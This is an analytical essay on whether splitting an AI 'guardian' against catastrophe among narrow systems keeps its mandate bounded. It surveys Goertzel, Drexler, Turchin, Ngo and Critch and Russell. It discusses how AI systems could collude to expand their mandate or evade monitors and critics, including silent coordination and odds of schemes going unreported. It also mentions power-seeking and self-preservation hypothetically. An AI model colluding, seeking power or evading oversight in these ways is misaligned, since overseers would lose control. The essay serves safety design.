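# Dividing catastrophe prevention among separate narrow AI systems

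## The proposal and the problem it is meant to solve

An AI guardian is a hypothetical AI system that would protect humanity from catastrophes too fast or too well hidden for governments to stop, such as an engineered pandemic or an attack by another AI system that has escaped human control. Writers on AI risk have discussed the idea for well over a decade, usually as a last resort, because a system able to stop any catastrophe could also do many other things. One suggestion for keeping it within bounds is to divide the work among several narrow AI systems, each with its own task and objective. Supporters expect the division to limit what the systems can do together. Opponents expect that systems that have to coordinate will end up acting as a single guardian. A third, constitutional view holds that the division lasts only if the separate systems and their owners can check one another.

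### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The usual reference for the single guardian is *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, an essay by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011). Goertzel thought the Singularity, the supposed point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow, was probably near, and that nobody could tell how it would turn out. Nobody knew how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would stay friendly, and he thought nobody could halt technology either. So he suggested building a moderately superhuman machine as a stopgap, to keep the planet under control while humanity worked out how to build the more powerful kind safely.

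The nanny would have general intelligence somewhat above the human level. Goertzel compares the gap to the one between humans and apes. It would be connected to powerful surveillance systems all over the world, online and in physical space. It would control a very large force of robots and have links to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of homes and buildings. It would also have explicit goals and a mechanism that picks whatever action it calculates will serve them best.

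Some of those goals limit what the nanny can do. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, rapidly raising its own intelligence, or taking any action that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance. It would have to stay open to thoughtful people who believe it is misreading its goals. Within 200 years (a number Goertzel admits is arbitrary), it would have to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI. Other goals would require it to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and to prevent the development of technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out the rest.

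Goertzel rested the case on five premises: halting technological progress is not feasible; progress lets people do more damage with less money and skill; humans will become less and less able to monitor it all; a nanny is much easier to build than a reliably good Singularity; and holding back technology permanently or for a very long time is undesirable. The last premise is a value judgment, and the nanny would not necessarily follow it. In a later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), Goertzel considered both a nanny that might only delay the Singularity and one that would prevent it forever.

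He was candid about the weak points. He called the danger that the machine might misinterpret its goals a tough problem without a perfect solution. To the objection that someone might find a fatal flaw just after the launch, with no way to undo it, he replied only "Oops." Others doubted that the nanny was the easier project. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, report Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's criticism that making the nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI.

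Goertzel limits how the nanny may change, how long it may rule and how unpopular it may become, but not which subjects it may deal with. A single system watches everything, judges everything and commands the robots.

### Why the mandate tends to grow

A system's mandate is what people have authorised it to watch, decide and do. "Prevent catastrophe" sets a poor limit on a mandate because anything that affects the chance of catastrophe becomes relevant. Under Goertzel's own list, the nanny would ban even a technology that endangers no one if it threatened the nanny's other work, which includes ending scarcity. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, summarise a more general argument, due to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, that extra resources and continued existence help an agent towards nearly any goal. Goertzel answered that Omohundro's reasoning applies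 to AI systems competing with rough equals, and that the nanny would have none. But that holds only while the nanny keeps rivals from appearing, which gives it a reason to watch more. The blogger dynomight, in *The second system problem*, reaches the same conclusion without assuming the machine has any ambition. A guardian with limited abilities, or one that may only answer questions, loses to a dangerous AI without those restrictions. So its builders expand its mandate, closing a real gap in the protection each time. They give it control of the weapons systems, then the monitoring of the biosphere and the authority to release viruses against a plague, and in the end perhaps an order to stop anyone from building a new AI.

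The people in charge have reasons of their own to extend the mandate. Turchin, in *Narrow AI Nanny*, supposes that a state gains control of the world through AI in order to prevent a dangerous superintelligence, and concludes that it would then have to look after all global problems, including climate change. Powers granted for an emergency also tend to outlast it. In the LessWrong discussion of Goertzel's essay that Althaus (2011) opened with *LINK*, Richard Kennaway gave the example of the British income tax, which Parliament introduced in 1842 as a temporary measure and has renewed every year since. This is only one example, and governments do give up some emergency powers. But a guardian's powers are harder to withdraw than most, because it is hard to show that a decade without disasters would have been just as safe without the guardian, while any disaster it misses becomes an argument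 for giving it more to watch. Mandate expansion is this kind of growth, in which a system or group of systems comes to watch, decide or do more than people authorised.

### One duty for each system

The proposal takes the list of things a guardian would have to do and gives each of them to a different machine. A guardian duty is one task in preventing catastrophe. A single guardian is one AI system that holds all the duties. A narrow system holds one, and its objective, its abilities, its data or its powers to act keep it there. Stated exactly, the proposal is that

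1. each guardian duty goes to a different narrow system;
2. no two of these systems pursue the same objective;
3. no AI system has the general task of preventing catastrophe;
4. under this arrangement, the combined mandate will not grow beyond the sum of the mandates that people wrote down.

Points 1 to 3 describe a design, and point 4 is a prediction about how the design will behave. Most of the dispute is about whether that prediction is true.

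Under the proposal, each system has a narrow task, and none is instructed to save the world. For example, a compute (processing power) monitor watches data centres' chips and electricity use for signs that someone is training a powerful AI model without a licence. A DNA-order screener checks laboratories' orders for synthetic DNA and holds back any that resemble part of a dangerous pathogen. A threat-response system acts only once an attack is under way, when it isolates networks, shuts down compromised machines and alerts hospitals.

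*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives some support for treating these duties as distinct. It separates preventing a dangerous action, interrupting a cascade of failures and keeping the capacity to recover because each needs its own evidence that it works, though it acknowledges that the three overlap in practice. But dividing the duties does not remove the power needed to perform them. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a tautology that any means of preventing omnicide, the killing of everyone, requires the power to prevent it to exist somewhere, in one place or in many. If the three systems could together stop every attack, they would together hold that power, so the proposal depends on the power being safer when divided.

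### How it differs from a team of guardians

This proposal is easy to confuse with another that also replaces one AI system with many. A 2019 classification by Turchin, Denkenberger and Green helps to tell them apart. It divides the ways of making every AI on Earth safe into four groups: no advanced AI exists; one AI prevents the creation of others; a net of many AIs acts as a police force; or humans become part of the AI systems. Goertzel's nanny belongs to the one-AI group.

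The members of the net are superhuman general systems with different final values. They watch one another, settle conflicts by negotiation and trade, and together outmatch any rogue system. A forum essay, *preventing the apocalypse with power distribution theory*, sketches a similar arrangement in which independent developers build several systems of comparable capability, the systems audit one another for dangerous behaviour, and significant actions need agreement among several of them. In the example, three general systems would each watch the data centres, the DNA orders and the attacks, and if one went wrong, the other two could overrule it. Under the narrow proposal, no system can do another's job, so if the screener fails, dangerous orders go unscreened. The narrow proposal seeks safety by avoiding the overlap that the net relies on, so an argument for one may count against the other.

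Turchin and colleagues list four levels of AI Nanny: a surveillance network with little intelligence of its own, a system that draws its strength from vast data, "AI police" made up of a net of narrow AIs, and the full superhuman machine that Goertzel described. The third level is the closest match to the proposal in their classification, but they file all four under the one-AI heading. This is awkward for the proposal, because it means that a set of narrow systems doing an AI Nanny's work still counts as an AI Nanny. They also remark that an open network of AI teams might evolve towards an AI Nanny made of many distributed nodes. They argue neither point at length, but the second anticipates the main objection to the proposal.

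No one seems to have published the proposal as a complete design. It is an assembly of parts:

- The guardian and its tasks come from Goertzel.
- The use of narrow systems for those tasks comes from Turchin, who wanted to avoid building a superintelligence. Limiting the mandate was not his purpose, and his plan requires the strategic coordination of the separate projects "into one workable system".
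- The general idea that many specialised services could replace one all-purpose agent comes from K. Eric Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute.
- Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adds conditions, such as diverse systems and constrained communication, under which collusion (cooperation among AI systems against the intentions of the people they serve) becomes fragile.

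Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* lists "limited AI" and "AI checks and balances" as separate hopes, and the proposal in effect combines them. Its defenders have to show that the parts work together, which none of these writings was meant to do.

### Five things a design can divide

"Separate systems" can mean at least five things, and a design may achieve one of them while leaving the others joined.

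- The objectives are separate if the monitor earns its score for finding unlicensed training runs, the screener for catching dangerous orders and the response system for ending attacks quickly. They stay joined if the developers reward all three for lowering one overall estimate of catastrophic risk, even when everything else about the systems differs.
- Abilities are what a system can do, whatever its task. Developers can make many specialised systems from one foundation model, a large general model that they adapt by further training or by instructions. A screener of this kind can recognise a gene from a pathogen, but it may also be able to write software and plan a shutdown of a data centre. Three systems made this way can have three objectives and one set of abilities.
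- The data are separate if the screener never sees the data centres' records and the monitor never sees the DNA customers. Three models from three developers, in the hands of three agencies, lose this separation once they all read from the same database.
- Powers to act can stay joined in a less obvious way. Suppose the monitor and the screener may only report, and the response system may act on any report about anything. Three systems now do the watching, but one does all the enforcing.
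- Institutions are the bodies in charge. A single ministry could own three programs that share no code, no data and no objective, and still rewrite the instructions of any of them in an afternoon.

Turchin's plan is a clear case of partial division. He expects the narrow AIs to arise inside the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, probably the United States or China. The AIs have narrow abilities, but their purpose, data, powers and institution all belong to one owner. He acknowledges that an overcentralised system often has a dangerous blind spot at its own centre, and wonders whether a horizontal arrangement could avoid it.

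The difference between objectives and abilities matters here because the proposal is usually described as systems that share no objective, which leaves out their abilities. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a reason to think the description should cover abilities too. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system tends towards catastrophe if it pursues a fixed consequentialist objective, meaning a goal that scores the system by the results it brings about and that nobody revises along the way. Simple or even random behaviour would be safe under the same conditions. The paper also finds that constraining the system's capabilities by the right amount both averts catastrophe and yields valuable outcomes.

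Applied to the example, the result suggests that a narrow goal does not make a system safe if the system is very capable. A screener whose goal is to let through as few dangerous orders as possible could achieve it by putting every DNA company out of business. Software that only compares sequences against a list could not attempt this, and it is not known whether any real screener would meet the conditions of the proof. Still, the result offers little reassurance about a design that pursues three objectives with one very capable foundation model, and more about a design that uses three weak programs.

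### Three routes to mandate expansion

The mandate can expand when a single system outgrows its task. The compute monitor, for example, might start by tracking chips and electricity. If someone hides a training run by spreading it over many small sites, the monitor's owners might add the purchase records of hardware dealers, then the movements of known engineers. Each addition improves detection, and the system still has one duty and one objective, but it now watches people. Similar pressure can also change what kind of system it is. Turchin and colleagues cite the essayist Gwern's argument that AI tools tend to turn into agents, systems that act on their own, because agency makes them more effective. Limits on a system's abilities and data counter this kind of growth, but a separate objective does not, since the monitor in this example expands while still pursuing its original objective.

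The systems can also jointly do something that nobody authorised any of them to do. Suppose the monitor flags a biotechnology firm for unusual computing, the screener holds one of the firm's orders as a precaution, and the response system treats the two warnings as an attack and cuts off the firm's network. The firm cannot operate for a week, although each system followed its instructions and none was given the power to close companies. Collusion could produce the same result, but an exchange of outputs is enough, with or without a coordinator (a person, institution or other AI that combines the outputs and directs the systems). In the discussion under Althaus's post, the commenter jimrandomh pointed out a related loophole in Goertzel's nanny. A rule against actions that most humans would oppose can fail if the machine splits a highly objectionable action into innocent-looking pieces. With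 separate systems, the action is already split, and each piece has a different overseer, who may not see the whole.

Finally, people can merge the systems. After a narrowly avoided catastrophe, a government may put all three under one office because an inquiry found that the monitor's warning never reached the people running the response system. Or a contractor may replace three ageing programs with one general model because it costs less to maintain. Either can happen without an AI system misbehaving, and no software feature can rule it out. Only the law and the independence of the institutions in charge could prevent a merger, and giving the three systems different objectives does not provide either.

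## The case that separation limits the mandate

Defenders of the division rely on the view that an AI system can be extremely good at a task without having any goal beyond it. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) states this view most fully. It is about advanced AI in general, but most of the case for separating a guardian's duties can be built from its argument.

### Services rather than one agent

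An AI service, in Drexler's sense, performs a task with a bounded result, using bounded resources and bounded time. The task can be narrow even if the service needs very broad knowledge to do it. In machine translation, one of his main examples, a good translator may need to know a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology, but it uses all of this to turn one text into another, and then the task is over.

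A DNA-order screener built as a service would take one order and return either "release" or "hold." A plan to put DNA companies out of business would not raise its score, because its developers would score only its answer to that order and give no credit for preventing others.

A collection of such services could still do almost anything, because some of them develop new services for jobs that no existing system can do. Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services and regards it as a form of general intelligence, although no single system in it has to be general.

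Drexler uses a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern to answer the objection that the collection is simply one large agent. The theorem shows that if an agent's choices meet certain consistency conditions, it acts as though it assigned every outcome x a utility u(x) and picked the action with the highest expected utility, Σ p(x)u(x), where p(x) is the probability of x under that action. Each service may well meet these conditions, but a group of them need not, and there is no standard way to combine their utilities into one.

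Suppose the three guardian systems vote on how to spend an emergency budget. They can inspect data centres (A), retest DNA orders (B) or isolate networks (C). From best to worst, the compute monitor ranks these A, B, C; the screener ranks them B, C, A; and the response system ranks them C, A, B. By two votes to one, the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each system's ranking is consistent, but no utility function fits the group's choices, because it would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

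This shows only that a group of services need not be an agent, so a particular group could still be one. A coordinator that settled the votes by its own ranking would make the group's choices consistent again. Drexler concedes that people could combine services into a full agent and that agent-like behaviour could emerge without anyone intending it, and he thinks the conditions for avoiding this need further study. Inconsistency also does not make a group safe. In the earlier example, the three systems that together closed a biotechnology firm for a week did not need a common utility function to do so.

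Large language models arrived soon after the report. In *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged that his abstract model still fitted reality "quite well", although the technology was far from anything he had anticipated.

### From bounded tasks to a bounded mandate

Applied to a guardian, the argument has four premises:

1. The work of a guardian decomposes into bounded tasks.
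2. A system with a bounded task gains nothing from a wider mandate.
3. Several such systems can expand their mandate jointly only by colluding.
4. Designers can make collusion fragile.

If all four hold, no system has a reason to expand its own mandate, and a joint attempt by several systems will probably fail. Together, their mandates should then cover only what people wrote down, unless people change them.

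Drexler's best worked example is medical research. Nate Soares had warned that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap test subjects. Drexler replies that nobody has to give the whole task to one system. Cancer research consists of developing techniques, running experiments, modelling biological systems, reviewing rival proposals and allocating money, and different systems could do each of these under the supervision that the law already requires. The example is a good one, but a guardian against catastrophe faces attackers who study its methods in order to defeat them, and cancer researchers face no such opponent. Showing that a guardian's work can also be divided would require trials in which a red team, a group playing the attacker, stages the same attacks against a divided guardian and a single one. The divided guardian should miss no more attacks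 than the single one, including attacks that span the duties of several of its systems.

Readers raised almost this question in the comments on Rohin Shah's (2019) LessWrong summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*. A commenter, apparently avturchin, objected that services had no built-in way to stop other people from creating dangerous AI agents, and that an "AI police" run as a service could be less effective than one that was itself an agent. Wei Dai agreed, arguing that a service is bounded by definition and an agent is not. Shah replied that looking through surveillance for rule-breaking is a fairly bounded task, which people were already automating. Wei Dai then asked who would deal with the threats that evaded the surveillance. Shah accepted that this was less clear, but hoped that "be the police" could be divided into subtasks that no longer look like the work of an agent.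 He connected this to the factored cognition hypothesis, the idea that people can break complex thinking into small, largely self-contained pieces.

Shah did not list the subtasks. For an attacker loose on a network, they might be to collect traces, predict the next target, isolate it, and check whether the attack has stopped. Each step is bounded, but if the attack has not stopped, the steps have to be repeated, possibly many times and for new targets. Whoever or whatever decides to continue has the open-ended task of defeating the attacker. The decomposition may succeed if a person makes that decision, though the response will be somewhat slower, but having software make it would bring back much of the agent that the decomposition was meant to replace.

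Wei Dai also doubted that the defenders would have enough time. Drexler thinks a well-prepared world could withstand dangerous agents that appear later, which assumes a period when defenders have highly capable services but nobody has built such an agent. Wei Dai asked why someone would not assemble an agent from those services as soon as they existed. If he is right, the narrow systems will face capable opponents from the start. A single guardian would have this problem too. Another commenter, litvand, pointed out that any aligned AI, one that does what people intend, would need a head start over unaligned AI, because its goal is more complicated and human oversight takes time.

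**A narrow system gains nothing from a wider mandate.** Drexler accepts Omohundro and Bostrom's argument that AI systems will tend to seek resources and survival, but only for goals that have indefinite scope and concern the indefinite future. A system that only has to translate a sentence would waste effort by accumulating resources for later. He adds that strong optimisation, which many writers treat as a source of danger, can narrow a system further, because engineers who improve a machine for one purpose remove whatever does not serve it. A racing car, for example, has no room for a busload of passengers. Optimisation narrows an AI system in this way when its objective is limited in space, time and scope, and its score includes a penalty for resource use and side effects.

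However, the premise is too strong as stated, because a bounded system can still gain a good deal from extra data or powers that help with its task. For example, a monitor that only had to classify one data centre's activity on one night would do so more accurately with hardware dealers' purchase records. Penalising the monitor for every record it reads would reduce this incentive, provided that the owners set the penalty high enough and keep it there.

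Drexler says that human organisations that use AI services would naturally pursue instrumental goals "hotly", even if the services do not. So bounded tasks may remove the pressure to expand from the software but leave it with the agency that runs the software.

To find evidence for this premise, researchers would have to offer trained systems extra data, permissions and running time, and record whether they take more than their task requires. The tests should include systems that learn or plan while in use. Shah thought Drexler had not addressed the worry about such systems, because Drexler's reassurance applies most clearly to systems that finish learning before deployment.

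The claim that separate systems can expand their mandate jointly only through collusion is false if taken literally, as the closure of the biotechnology firm shows. Drexler himself expects unintended, perverse interactions among some sets of services to be routine. A more plausible claim is that the systems will not deliberately pursue a wider mandate together unless they collude. This could be checked by using operating records to trace each unauthorised joint action back through the messages that led to it and see whether any system had departed from its own task to help another. But even if this narrower claim is true, the argument does not cover accidents or mergers ordered by a government, so a defender of the proposal needs some other protection against both.

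### Making collusion fragile

Drexler asks how to arrange the individual systems, without assuming they are trustworthy, so that one with bad goals would still expect to lose by colluding. He lists five conditions that help collusion and five that disrupt it. The later version in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adds communication to both lists. The three guardian systems compare with these conditions as follows.

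| | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | The monitor, screener and response system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | few systems have to take part | many have to take part | Three is few. |
| Defectors | a partial scheme can succeed | one refusal ruins the scheme | Hiding a training run needs only the monitor's silence. Closing a company may need all three. |
| Similarity | the systems share histories and objectives | they have different histories and some oppose others | Their objectives differ, but none has the job of catching another out. A shared foundation model would give them a shared history. |
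| Communication | any system can contact any other freely | information passes through a few limited channels | The response system has to hear from the other two, though short alerts in a fixed format may be enough. |
| Repetition | the systems decide repeatedly and see one another's actions | each decision stands alone and most actions are hidden | The duties last for years, and everyone can see when a network goes down. |
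| Common knowledge | all the systems know these circumstances, and know that the others know | they lack shared knowledge of their situation | A democracy would probably publish the laws that set the mandates. |

The plain three-system design does badly by these standards, most seriously because it lacks critics. In Drexler's design, several systems propose answers to the same question and others look for faults in them, so any one critic can expose a deceptive answer. The narrow proposal avoids such overlap to keep mandates small. It gives each duty to exactly one system, so if the monitor does not report a training run, neither of the others can detect the omission.

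A defender can fix this by allowing overlap within a duty but not between duties. Each duty could have two competing systems and a critic, for a total of nine systems, and a tenth could audit samples of all their records. The auditor would work across duties, which the other systems are not allowed to do, so it should have no power except to report.

Other conditions are easier to meet for some duties than for others. Drexler suggests using fixed copies of a model that keep no memory from one case to the next, which turns a long relationship into a series of unconnected decisions. The screener could work this way because it can judge each order without remembering earlier ones. The response system has to remember what the attacker did an hour ago, so at best its memory could be cleared between attacks.

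Superintelligent systems might also collude without communicating. Each might infer that others like it exist and arrive at the same scheme by reasoning alone. Drexler answers that systems capable of this would also infer that different kinds of systems exist, some tasked with exposing deception, and would see that the scheme was risky or impossible. This answer is reasonable if such systems do exist, so the diversity of the ten systems matters more than their number.

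Suppose a scheme succeeds only if none of ten systems reports it, and each independently reports it with probability 0.2. The probability that no system reports it is 0.8^10 ≈ 0.107, or about 11%. With three systems, that probability would be 0.8^3 = 0.512, or about 51%, and it takes 21 systems to bring it below 1%.

The figure of 0.2 is only an illustration, and the result assumes that the ten systems decide independently. If they are copies of one model that either all report or all stay silent, the scheme has an 80% chance of going unreported, and adding more copies doesn't lower it. If a shared flaw makes all ten act alike half the time, and they decide independently the other half, the chance is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.107 ≈ 45%, still much higher than 11%. The calculation also assumes that all ten can notice the scheme. If the scheme is to hide a training run, only the two monitors, their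 critic and the auditor have to stay silent, and the chance that all four do is 0.8^4, or about 41%.

A self-interested system that would lose its position if caught has good reason not to attempt a conspiracy with an 89% chance of exposure. But the remaining 11% chance that a conspiracy goes unreported is too high to reassure the public when the systems involved guard against pandemics.

Someone who accepts Drexler's argument may still think that preventing collusion takes careful design and a large ensemble. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects that two very capable systems in an unconstrained game, such as a debate in which each attacks the other's answers, would almost certainly collude, and he could be right about that case. Drexler bases his argument on game theory and existing good engineering practice, and he reports no experiments on collusion. To test it, researchers would need to give real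 systems a motive and an opportunity to collude, then measure how often each system reports the others and how strongly the reports are correlated.

His argument also concerns oracles, a term from Bostrom that *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* explains as question-answering AI that is not an agent. The monitor and the screener come close to this. The monitor flags data centres that appear to be training a large model, the screener flags sequences that look dangerous, and critics can examine either answer before anyone relies on it. The argument is weakest for the response system, which has the most power to do harm, because it acts instead of answering questions. If it isolates a hospital's network, the hospital may have been offline for an hour by the time a critic objects.

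### Leaving the choice of plan to people

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler addresses the problem of action with what he calls an agency architecture, modelled on human organisations. AI models compete to propose plans and criticise them. People choose a plan, with advice from other systems that compete to identify problems. Specialised agents carry it out in small steps, within a budget and a schedule. Additional systems monitor the work and report to people, who can revise the plan.

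For the response system, most of this would have to happen before an attack. Models would draft procedures, other models would look for ways to defeat or abuse them, and officials would adopt one. It might let the system isolate a network for up to six hours but never cut off electricity. During the attack, the system would choose which networks to isolate, within those limits. This follows the distinction between tactics and strategy in *Reframing Superintelligence*. Competition pushes people to hand tactical decisions, such as when to launch a defensive missile, to machines because machines are faster. Strategy rarely needs that speed. Drexler's example is US nuclear strategy, which people planned and revised over decades even though it provides for an immediate counterstrike.

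On this account the mandate is whatever the officials approved, which is a limit if they approve something specific. But Drexler also says that strategies approved by people could allow great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances. Such an allowance would be dangerous for a guardian, since almost everything it exists to deal with is extraordinary.

The mandate could also expand through the plans a system produces. Wei Dai asked what would prevent a bounded planning service, when asked for a plan to cure cancer, from producing one that involved human extinction and deceiving anyone who might stop it. He had in mind a developer who removed the human reviewer to save time. Shah conceded that the dangerous subgoals could reappear "one level up", in the plan rather than in the service that wrote it, but he thought they would be easier to find and fix there. Another commenter, Peter McCluskey,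 doubted that Drexler would consider "cure cancer" a safe goal to give to software. In his reading of the report, people should first break that goal into narrower tasks.

A guardian's mandate could expand without malice or collusion. Suppose officials ask a planning service how to prevent the next engineered pandemic, and it recommends giving the screener the medical records of everyone who orders DNA. The plan may be a good one, but the official who approves it expands the screener's mandate, and the screener has no part in the decision. Having people choose the plans therefore protects the mandate only if they consider whether to grant new data or powers separately from whether the plan would work. Asking the planning service narrower questions also helps, because "Which orders should have a second check?" leaves less room for such a recommendation than "How do we prevent a pandemic?"

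### What specialisation buys and what it costs

Narrow abilities offer some protection even where the argument about objectives fails. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers controlling a system's capabilities as well as its objectives and circumstances. The systems that concern him outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power, such as engineering or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they have strategic awareness, meaning that the models they plan with represent fairly accurately what gaining or keeping power would lead to.

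A program that compares DNA sequences with a list has neither of the last two properties, so it will not scheme to stay in operation, however badly its developers chose its objective. The response system, however, has to plan and to anticipate an attacker who will try to disable it, which requires some understanding of what it would lose. Specialisation does not rule out the first property either, because Carlsmith requires superiority only at some set of tasks that confer power, and defending the world's networks is surely one. The protection is therefore greatest for the screener and smallest for the response system.

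However, a divided guardian may perform worse. Shah expects AI services to come first, but a single integrated system to outperform them at most tasks once people can build one. His reason is that in deep learning, systems trained as a whole have tended to overtake those assembled from separately designed parts, for example in computer vision. Drexler thinks instead that broad abilities are best built from focused components, and that a unified agent looks simpler only because its complexity is hidden. Neither was discussing guardians, where many people could die if two systems failed to share information and so missed an attack.

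Partial integration can also erode the division gradually. A commenter, jvmncs, suggested under Shah's summary that developers could train connected services together, so that errors in one help to improve another. Shah replied that the information passing between the services would become more specialised and harder for people to interpret. If developers trained the monitor and the response system this way, the alerts might well become more useful to the response system, but inspectors could lose the ability to read them and to distinguish alerts from coordination between the two systems.

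## The case that coordination recreates a single guardian

Suppose a group trains an AI model without a licence, uses it to design a pathogen and orders the DNA in small pieces. The compute monitor may detect the training and the screener may detect the orders, but the response system can stop the group only if something connects the two findings. Opponents of dividing the work think this need to connect the systems will recreate a single guardian. Some expect the coordinator to become the guardian. Others expect the systems to bargain with each other until they act as one, with or without a coordinator. A more recent argument is that a network of limited systems can acquire general abilities that none of its members has.

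### The coordinator

Richard Ngo (2019) argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, a response to Drexler's report, that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one and that weak services are hard to combine into anything that performs as well as a unified agent. A response system that could work out who was behind an attack, what they would do next and how to stop them would need little help from the monitor or the screener, but it would already be most of a single guardian. A system that only disconnected the addresses on a list would be much safer, but somebody else would have to write the list.

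Ngo thinks whatever combines the services needs a broad understanding of the world. To direct them on a large scale, it would probably also need superhuman planning ability and very long training episodes, because it has to carry out complex plans and observe the results. Drexler's reassurance about bounded tasks does not apply well to such a system. If the coordinator has goals of its own, it can use the services to pursue them, and the better the services work together, the more it can do.

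Ngo had in mind an overseer for arbitrary tasks, whereas a guardian's coordinator would direct three systems with limited powers. If the response system accepts only commands to isolate networks for up to six hours, no coordinator can use it to cut off the electricity. The coordinator could still do harm by combining permitted actions, as in the closure of the biotechnology firm, but it would have far fewer actions available than Ngo's overseer.

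Efficiency is another reason to expect integration. Ngo points out that if many services need similar abilities, one system that has them all will probably be more efficient. For example, the monitor, the screener and the response system may all have to judge whether an organisation is lying about its work. A developer who has built a good model for this will be tempted to use it for all three tasks, and then to give it all three kinds of evidence at once.

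*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) gives a small example of what a coordinator adds. A user asks a supervisor program to find and fix gaps in a data system. The supervisor calls one agent to find the gaps, another to diagnose the cause from the logs and a third to run the repair. On the framework's scale of autonomous capability, each agent rates C3 and the whole system C4, because only the whole system can break a goal into steps and direct specialist agents to complete them. It falls short of C5 partly because its designers deliberately limited its chains of reasoning. These ratings are judgements about one example, but they support Ngo's view that combining systems adds ability, and suggest that designers can limit how much.

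Turchin's plan for a Narrow AI Nanny also requires combining systems, even though he favours narrow ones. He lists several kinds that might give a state a decisive advantage over its rivals, such as code breakers, simulations of the world and programs that win strategic games, and expects that the state would probably need several of them together. Some would be useless for policing afterwards. A program that wins a nuclear war game cannot find an illegal AI laboratory, for example, so the state would quickly have to add other systems. Turchin wants his AI police to differ from today's intelligence agencies mainly by having no blind spots, but systems that never combine their findings have blind spots between them by design. However, he was looking for complete control, so his plan is weaker evidence about a guardian whose owners would accept some gaps in return for a limited mandate.

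### A human coordinator, or a divided one

Defenders can reply that the coordinator could be a person. The cost in speed depends on the duty. A DNA order can wait a day while an official compares it with the monitor's reports, and usually the only harm is that a laboratory loses a day. But suppose malicious software doubles the number of machines it controls every ten minutes. A program that takes one minute to order a response lets that number grow by about 7%. An official who takes an hour lets it grow 64-fold, since 2^6 = 64. Three officials who each take an hour, one after another, let it grow by a factor of 2^18, or about 262,000, if there are that many machines to infect. I have chosen

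 these numbers only for illustration, but delay is expensive in any attack that grows exponentially.

Officials can avoid most of the delay by approving rules for the response system in advance, as Drexler suggests. But then no person has judged the particular attack.

Ngo also doubts that people would stay involved. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI system's strategic advice or on how another carries it out, he argues, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The narrow systems then merge into one that makes the decisions, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

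A public official's position is somewhat different, because the official's job is to authorise decisions, and the law can require that authorisation even if the official never improves the plan. This keeps a person formally involved. Auditors could test whether officials limit anything in practice by mixing bad recommendations with good ones and counting how many of the bad ones the officials reject.

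The coordinator could also be divided. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build it from bounded services, in which case the two would disagree mainly about how well the divided version could compete. One service could decide whether two reports concern the same organisation, another could propose a response, and a third could check the proposal against the mandates. Something has to combine these services, but it can be a fixed rule, such as "send an official the name of any organisation that two systems have flagged within 30 days." Such a rule cannot make its own plans, but an attacker can evade it by leaving 31 days between steps. The more judgement designers add to catch such attackers, the closer the rule comes to the coordinator Ngo described.

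### Bargaining without a coordinator

Even without a coordinator, the systems may still act as one if they can make deals with one another. Bargaining can give a group the consistency that the vote on the emergency budget lacked. An agreement is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no change to it would make one party better off without making another worse off. Under certain conditions, systems that reach an efficient agreement act as if maximising a single weighted sum of their objectives.

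The economist John Harsanyi published the best-known result of this kind in 1955. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that his proof contained a mistake, but others later gave their own proofs. His theorem assumes that the group already makes consistent choices, so it cannot by itself show that separate systems become one agent.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, do without that assumption. They consider an agent that acts for two principals, who may be people, companies or states. For every efficient policy the agent could follow, they prove that there are weights w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative and together equal to 1, such that the policy maximises

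w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂],

where E₁[U₁] is the utility that the first principal expects, given its own beliefs, and E₂[U₂] is the same for the second. The mathematics also covers two AI systems that choose a joint plan.

For example, suppose the screener can give the monitor its customers' records. The monitor would catch more unlicensed training and gain 3 points on its own score, but the screener would lose 2 points because some customers would move to suppliers that nobody screens. The monitor can also lend the screener its inspectors, in which case the monitor would lose 2 points and the screener would gain 3.

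| Agreement | Monitor's score | Screener's score | Sum with weights of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither favour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Records only | +3 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Inspectors only | −2 | +3 | 0.5 |
| Both favours | +1 | +1 | 1 |

Both systems gain 1 point if they trade favours, but neither gains anything if they consider each favour separately, because the system that would lose points refuses. The trade gives the highest weighted sum whenever the monitor's weight is between 0.4 and 0.6, and no weights make doing nothing the best choice. Someone who saw only their decisions could describe the pair as one agent that gives the two tasks roughly equal importance. The monitor's mandate has also expanded to include reading DNA customers' records, although each system was optimizing only its score on its own task.

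### When the weighted sum applies

The set of possible outcomes has to be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two possible outcomes is also possible. Critch and Russell ensure this by letting the agent choose randomly between policies at the start. Suppose the agent cannot randomize and the only possible scores are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The outcome (4, 4) is efficient, but no weights select it, because one of the others always has a weighted sum of at least 5.

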